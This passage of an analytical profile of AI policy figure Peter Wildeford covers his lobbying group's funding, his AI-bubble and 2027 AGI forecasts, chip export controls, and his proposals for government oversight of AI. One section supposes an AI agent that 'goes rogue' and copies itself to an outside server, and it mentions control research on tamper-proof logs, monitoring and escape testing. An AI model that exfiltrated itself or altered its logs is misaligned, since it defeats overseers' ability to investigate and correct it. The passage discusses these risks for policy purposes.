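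AIPN is small. It needed $1.17 million for 2025, and when it appealed for donations, individuals had given $629,000 and pledged another $125,000. One donor then gave the full $100,000 it sought through the appeal. About 65% of the money was for core staff and 20% for outside lobbying firms. Colson also runs a sister charity, the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and had a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, according to Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*.

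Some lawmakers have clearly been listening. At a House committee hearing on China, Representative Jill Tokuda told Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats" people face, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. It is harder to tell whether AIPN has changed how anyone votes. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, matches AIPN's work to two bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, but this overlap doesn't show that AIPN's lobbying shaped them.

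Wildeford has also become more openly political. In 2023 he would not solicit donations for candidates because RP was a charity. Before the 2026 primary in New York's 12th congressional district, he asked Effective Altruism Forum readers to tell friends in the district that they supported Alex Bores, and posted search filters to help find those friends. Bores had championed New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Wildeford also liked his concern for animal welfare. Charity employees can also back candidates in their own time, so the change may have little to do with Wildeford's new employer.

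### The newsletter and the forecaster

Wildeford makes many of his arguments in *The Power Law*, a free newsletter whose other listed authors are the IAPS researchers Oscar Delaney and Erich Grunewald. It covers AI and national security, and sometimes other news, such as the capture of Venezuela's leader Nicolás Maduro. Grunewald wrote some of its articles about chips, so only the articles Wildeford signed are a reliable guide to his own views.

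He has also discussed AI on television, including on *Good Morning America*. In late 2025 he talked about AGI with the comedian Ronny Chieng on *The Daily Show*, a satirical news programme. Wildeford later said that Chieng had "a bit of a script" and improvised a lot, while Wildeford himself had no script and didn't know what was coming. They did many takes, which gave him time to adapt.

Wildeford describes himself as a forecaster in the top 1% every year since 2022, and his MATS biography also mentions high finishes in several tournaments. These descriptions are his own and leave out which questions he answered and how his scores compared with other people's. A strong record would be good evidence that he weighs probabilities carefully, but weaker evidence about AGI, because forecasters build their records on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and AGI has not yet arrived.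 Wildeford accepts a similar limit when he writes about shares, warning that forecasting skill "doesn't give me magical insight into what the market will do".

### Is AI a bubble?

That warning comes from October 2025, when investors, central bankers and some AI executives were talking about a bubble. Wildeford's *AI is probably not a bubble* starts with the reasons to worry. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) had grown from $200 million in March 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. But the company expected to keep losing money until 2030, including $45 billion in 2028. It also planned to grow its yearly revenue from $10 billion to $100 billion in three years, which no US company had done in under seven.

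The financing was also circular. Nvidia would invest in OpenAI, OpenAI would spend the money on Nvidia's chips and on computing from Oracle, and Oracle would buy more Nvidia chips. If OpenAI missed its targets, its suppliers' shares could fall too.

Wildeford compared the AI boom with the dot-com bubble of the 1990s and Britain's railway bubble of the 1840s. Many dot-com companies lost money on each sale, but he thought AI companies had reasonable economics before counting the cost of new infrastructure. The railway comparison worried him more. Parliament authorised over 8,000 miles of track in about three years, rival companies built parallel lines, and thousands of investors lost fortunes even though the railways proved useful. He thought AI differed because companies were using new data centres as soon as they opened, and could use the chips for other things if demand for AI fell short.

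Wildeford compared the circular deals to a carmaker lending a customer the money for a car, which works if the customer repays. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could also pay for much of their building from existing profits. He thought the main question was whether AI would improve fast enough to cover its costs before payments were due.

Wildeford put the chance of a significant AI-driven correction within three years (by October 2028) at about 30%, with AI-heavy shares falling by more than 20%. He thought the most likely outcome, at about 55%, was that OpenAI would renegotiate some deals and raise money on worse terms while AI kept improving. The forecast could be hard to score, because shares can fall that far for several reasons at once and he didn't say how to decide whether AI was the cause.

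ArnoldIT's *AI Is a Winner* (2025) called "Probably" in the title of Wildeford's post a weasel word that weakened the prediction. This is unfair, since Wildeford gave a number and a deadline. A reader of the post made the better objection that shares are worth what companies will earn, and revenue is only part of that. The coding tool Cursor can switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so competition could hold down prices and wipe out profits even if AI transformed the economy. Wildeford's argument about demand doesn't answer this, because strong demand doesn't guarantee profits, as with the railways of the 1840s.

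### AGI in 2027

In 2025 Wildeford also wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2027. Two of his other posts that year help explain his caution. In one, he called GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, "a small step for intelligence", and he thought OpenAI had designed it mainly for everyday users. In the other, he explained why a much-discussed trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, might not yield a reliable forecast. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who expected AGI around 2029, recommended this analysis.

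METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026). That doesn't mean the model can work alone for nearly five hours, or that anyone could trust it with a task that long. One of the measure's main creators, writing for METR (2026), warned that people often overstate its precision and draw conclusions it can't support.

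Wildeford read the same trend more optimistically in his bubble post, as a sign that AI might eventually automate the whole economy. A reader accused him of a double standard, arguing that the tasks were mostly in software and that a worker who fails half the time can't replace anyone. Both of Wildeford's positions can be right, since AI could automate the economy eventually without doing so in 2027. But the reader's objection applies to both, and it supports his caution about the date better than his case for investors.

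Others also pushed back their AGI timelines that year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) described AGI before 2029 as "substantially less likely" than it had seemed before. AI had not reached the eight-hour horizons that very fast progress might have produced by the time it was published.

Progress then sped up. METR found that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, doubling every three and a half months. Redwood Research's later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found that several new models had beaten expectations, and that AI could now finish some easily checked software tasks that would take people months or years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that early in 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which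 AI rapidly improves AI. By November, METR was reporting horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Nobody can score Wildeford's forecast until the end of 2027, but it looks much less likely to be right than it did when he made it. The best remaining argument for it is that tasks with checkable answers are a narrow part of human work. It is unclear whether he still believes the forecast. In November 2026 he was asking new researchers to prepare for an emergency White House meeting about superintelligence, but he didn't say when he thought one might happen.

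### Chips as a bargaining tool

Wildeford has made two arguments for restricting China's access to advanced chips. In August 2025, he warned in *The Power Law* that loosening the restrictions "would surrender America's technological advantage" (Wildeford 2025). In 2026, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the restrictions could help bring about a pause in AI development.

He argued that China will agree to a mutual pause only if the alternative is "a race they're losing", which is more likely if it has fewer good chips. If the US first gave China equal access to computing power, China would be well placed to race and would have little reason to sign. He wrote that countries give up weapons as part of an arms treaty, not beforehand. He also thought the chip export controls, which began in October 2022, had already done most of their diplomatic damage, so easing them would give up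 the US advantage without winning back China's trust.

The forum user alesziegler thinks China won't accept second place in AI any more than the US would. If so, the likely outcomes are a continuing race or a deal that sets the same limit for both countries. This is compatible with Wildeford's argument, since he wants the US to keep its advantage until there is a treaty but doesn't say the treaty must preserve it. But alesziegler also worries that the controls give China less reason to avoid military aggression, and thinks this risk outweighs their benefits. Wildeford's comparison with arms control doesn't address that risk.

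His case also depends on what the US wants. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the controls as part of a strategy to slow China while American companies pursue AGI. A government with that aim might never trade its lead for a pause, and Wildeford's newsletter argument about keeping America's advantage would give it a reason to refuse.

### What he wants the government to do

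Chip controls would do less good if China could steal the best American models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. Wildeford cites a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that no leading AI company can keep out the most capable state hackers. He wants the US government to have a strategy for improving the companies' security.

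On his November 2026 MATS page, Wildeford also proposes an AI version of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. After a crash, the law requires the wreckage to be preserved, and investigators can demand evidence. But when an AI system "goes rogue", the company that built it decides how much outsiders can investigate. Under his proposal, if an AI agent copied itself to a server outside the company, investigators might be able to require the company to keep the agent's logs and hand them over, even if the logs were embarrassing.

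For that to work, the logs have to exist and the AI must not be able to alter them. Another of his projects would therefore turn research on AI control into rules the government could enforce. This research covers monitoring AI systems, keeping records they can't tamper with, and testing whether they can escape containment. Wildeford offers all of these as projects for MATS fellows, so they are research directions that he has not yet worked out as bills.

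### Those who want fewer rules, and those who want a halt

The Trump administration opposes new institutions of this kind. Forkast reported that in September 2026 all 20 G20 members endorsed principles that favour using existing regulators over creating new ones specifically for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said governments should not treat each new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". An investigator modelled on the NTSB would partly avoid this objection, because the NTSB recommends safety rules but doesn't write them. The investigator would still be a new public body with power over AI companies. Kratsios's approach works best where AI causes harm in a field that already has a regulator, such as aviation or medicine. It is less clear which existing agency would investigate an AI system that escaped from its developer.

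Some opponents of regulation also fear that it would make America lose its lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the US began with about ten times China's computing power, and that the safety measures under serious discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that chips matter far more to the race than safety rules do, which fits Wildeford's support for both.

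The opposite criticism is that Wildeford's proposals would leave companies free to keep building. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book on superintelligence Wildeford reviewed in September 2025, want a treaty to stop all work that could produce it. Soares told The Spectator that countries should be ready to bomb data centres as a last resort, "because otherwise you die". In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and again demanded a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

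If Soares is right, an accident investigator is a poor safeguard, because the worst accident may leave nobody alive to investigate it. Wildeford takes the danger seriously, and subtitled his review "If you're not at least a little doomy about AI, you're not paying attention". He comes close to a reply in his comments on chips, where he treats a pause as something the US would have to negotiate with China from a position of strength. But he doesn't explain in those comments what the US should do if superintelligence is close and China still refuses to sign.
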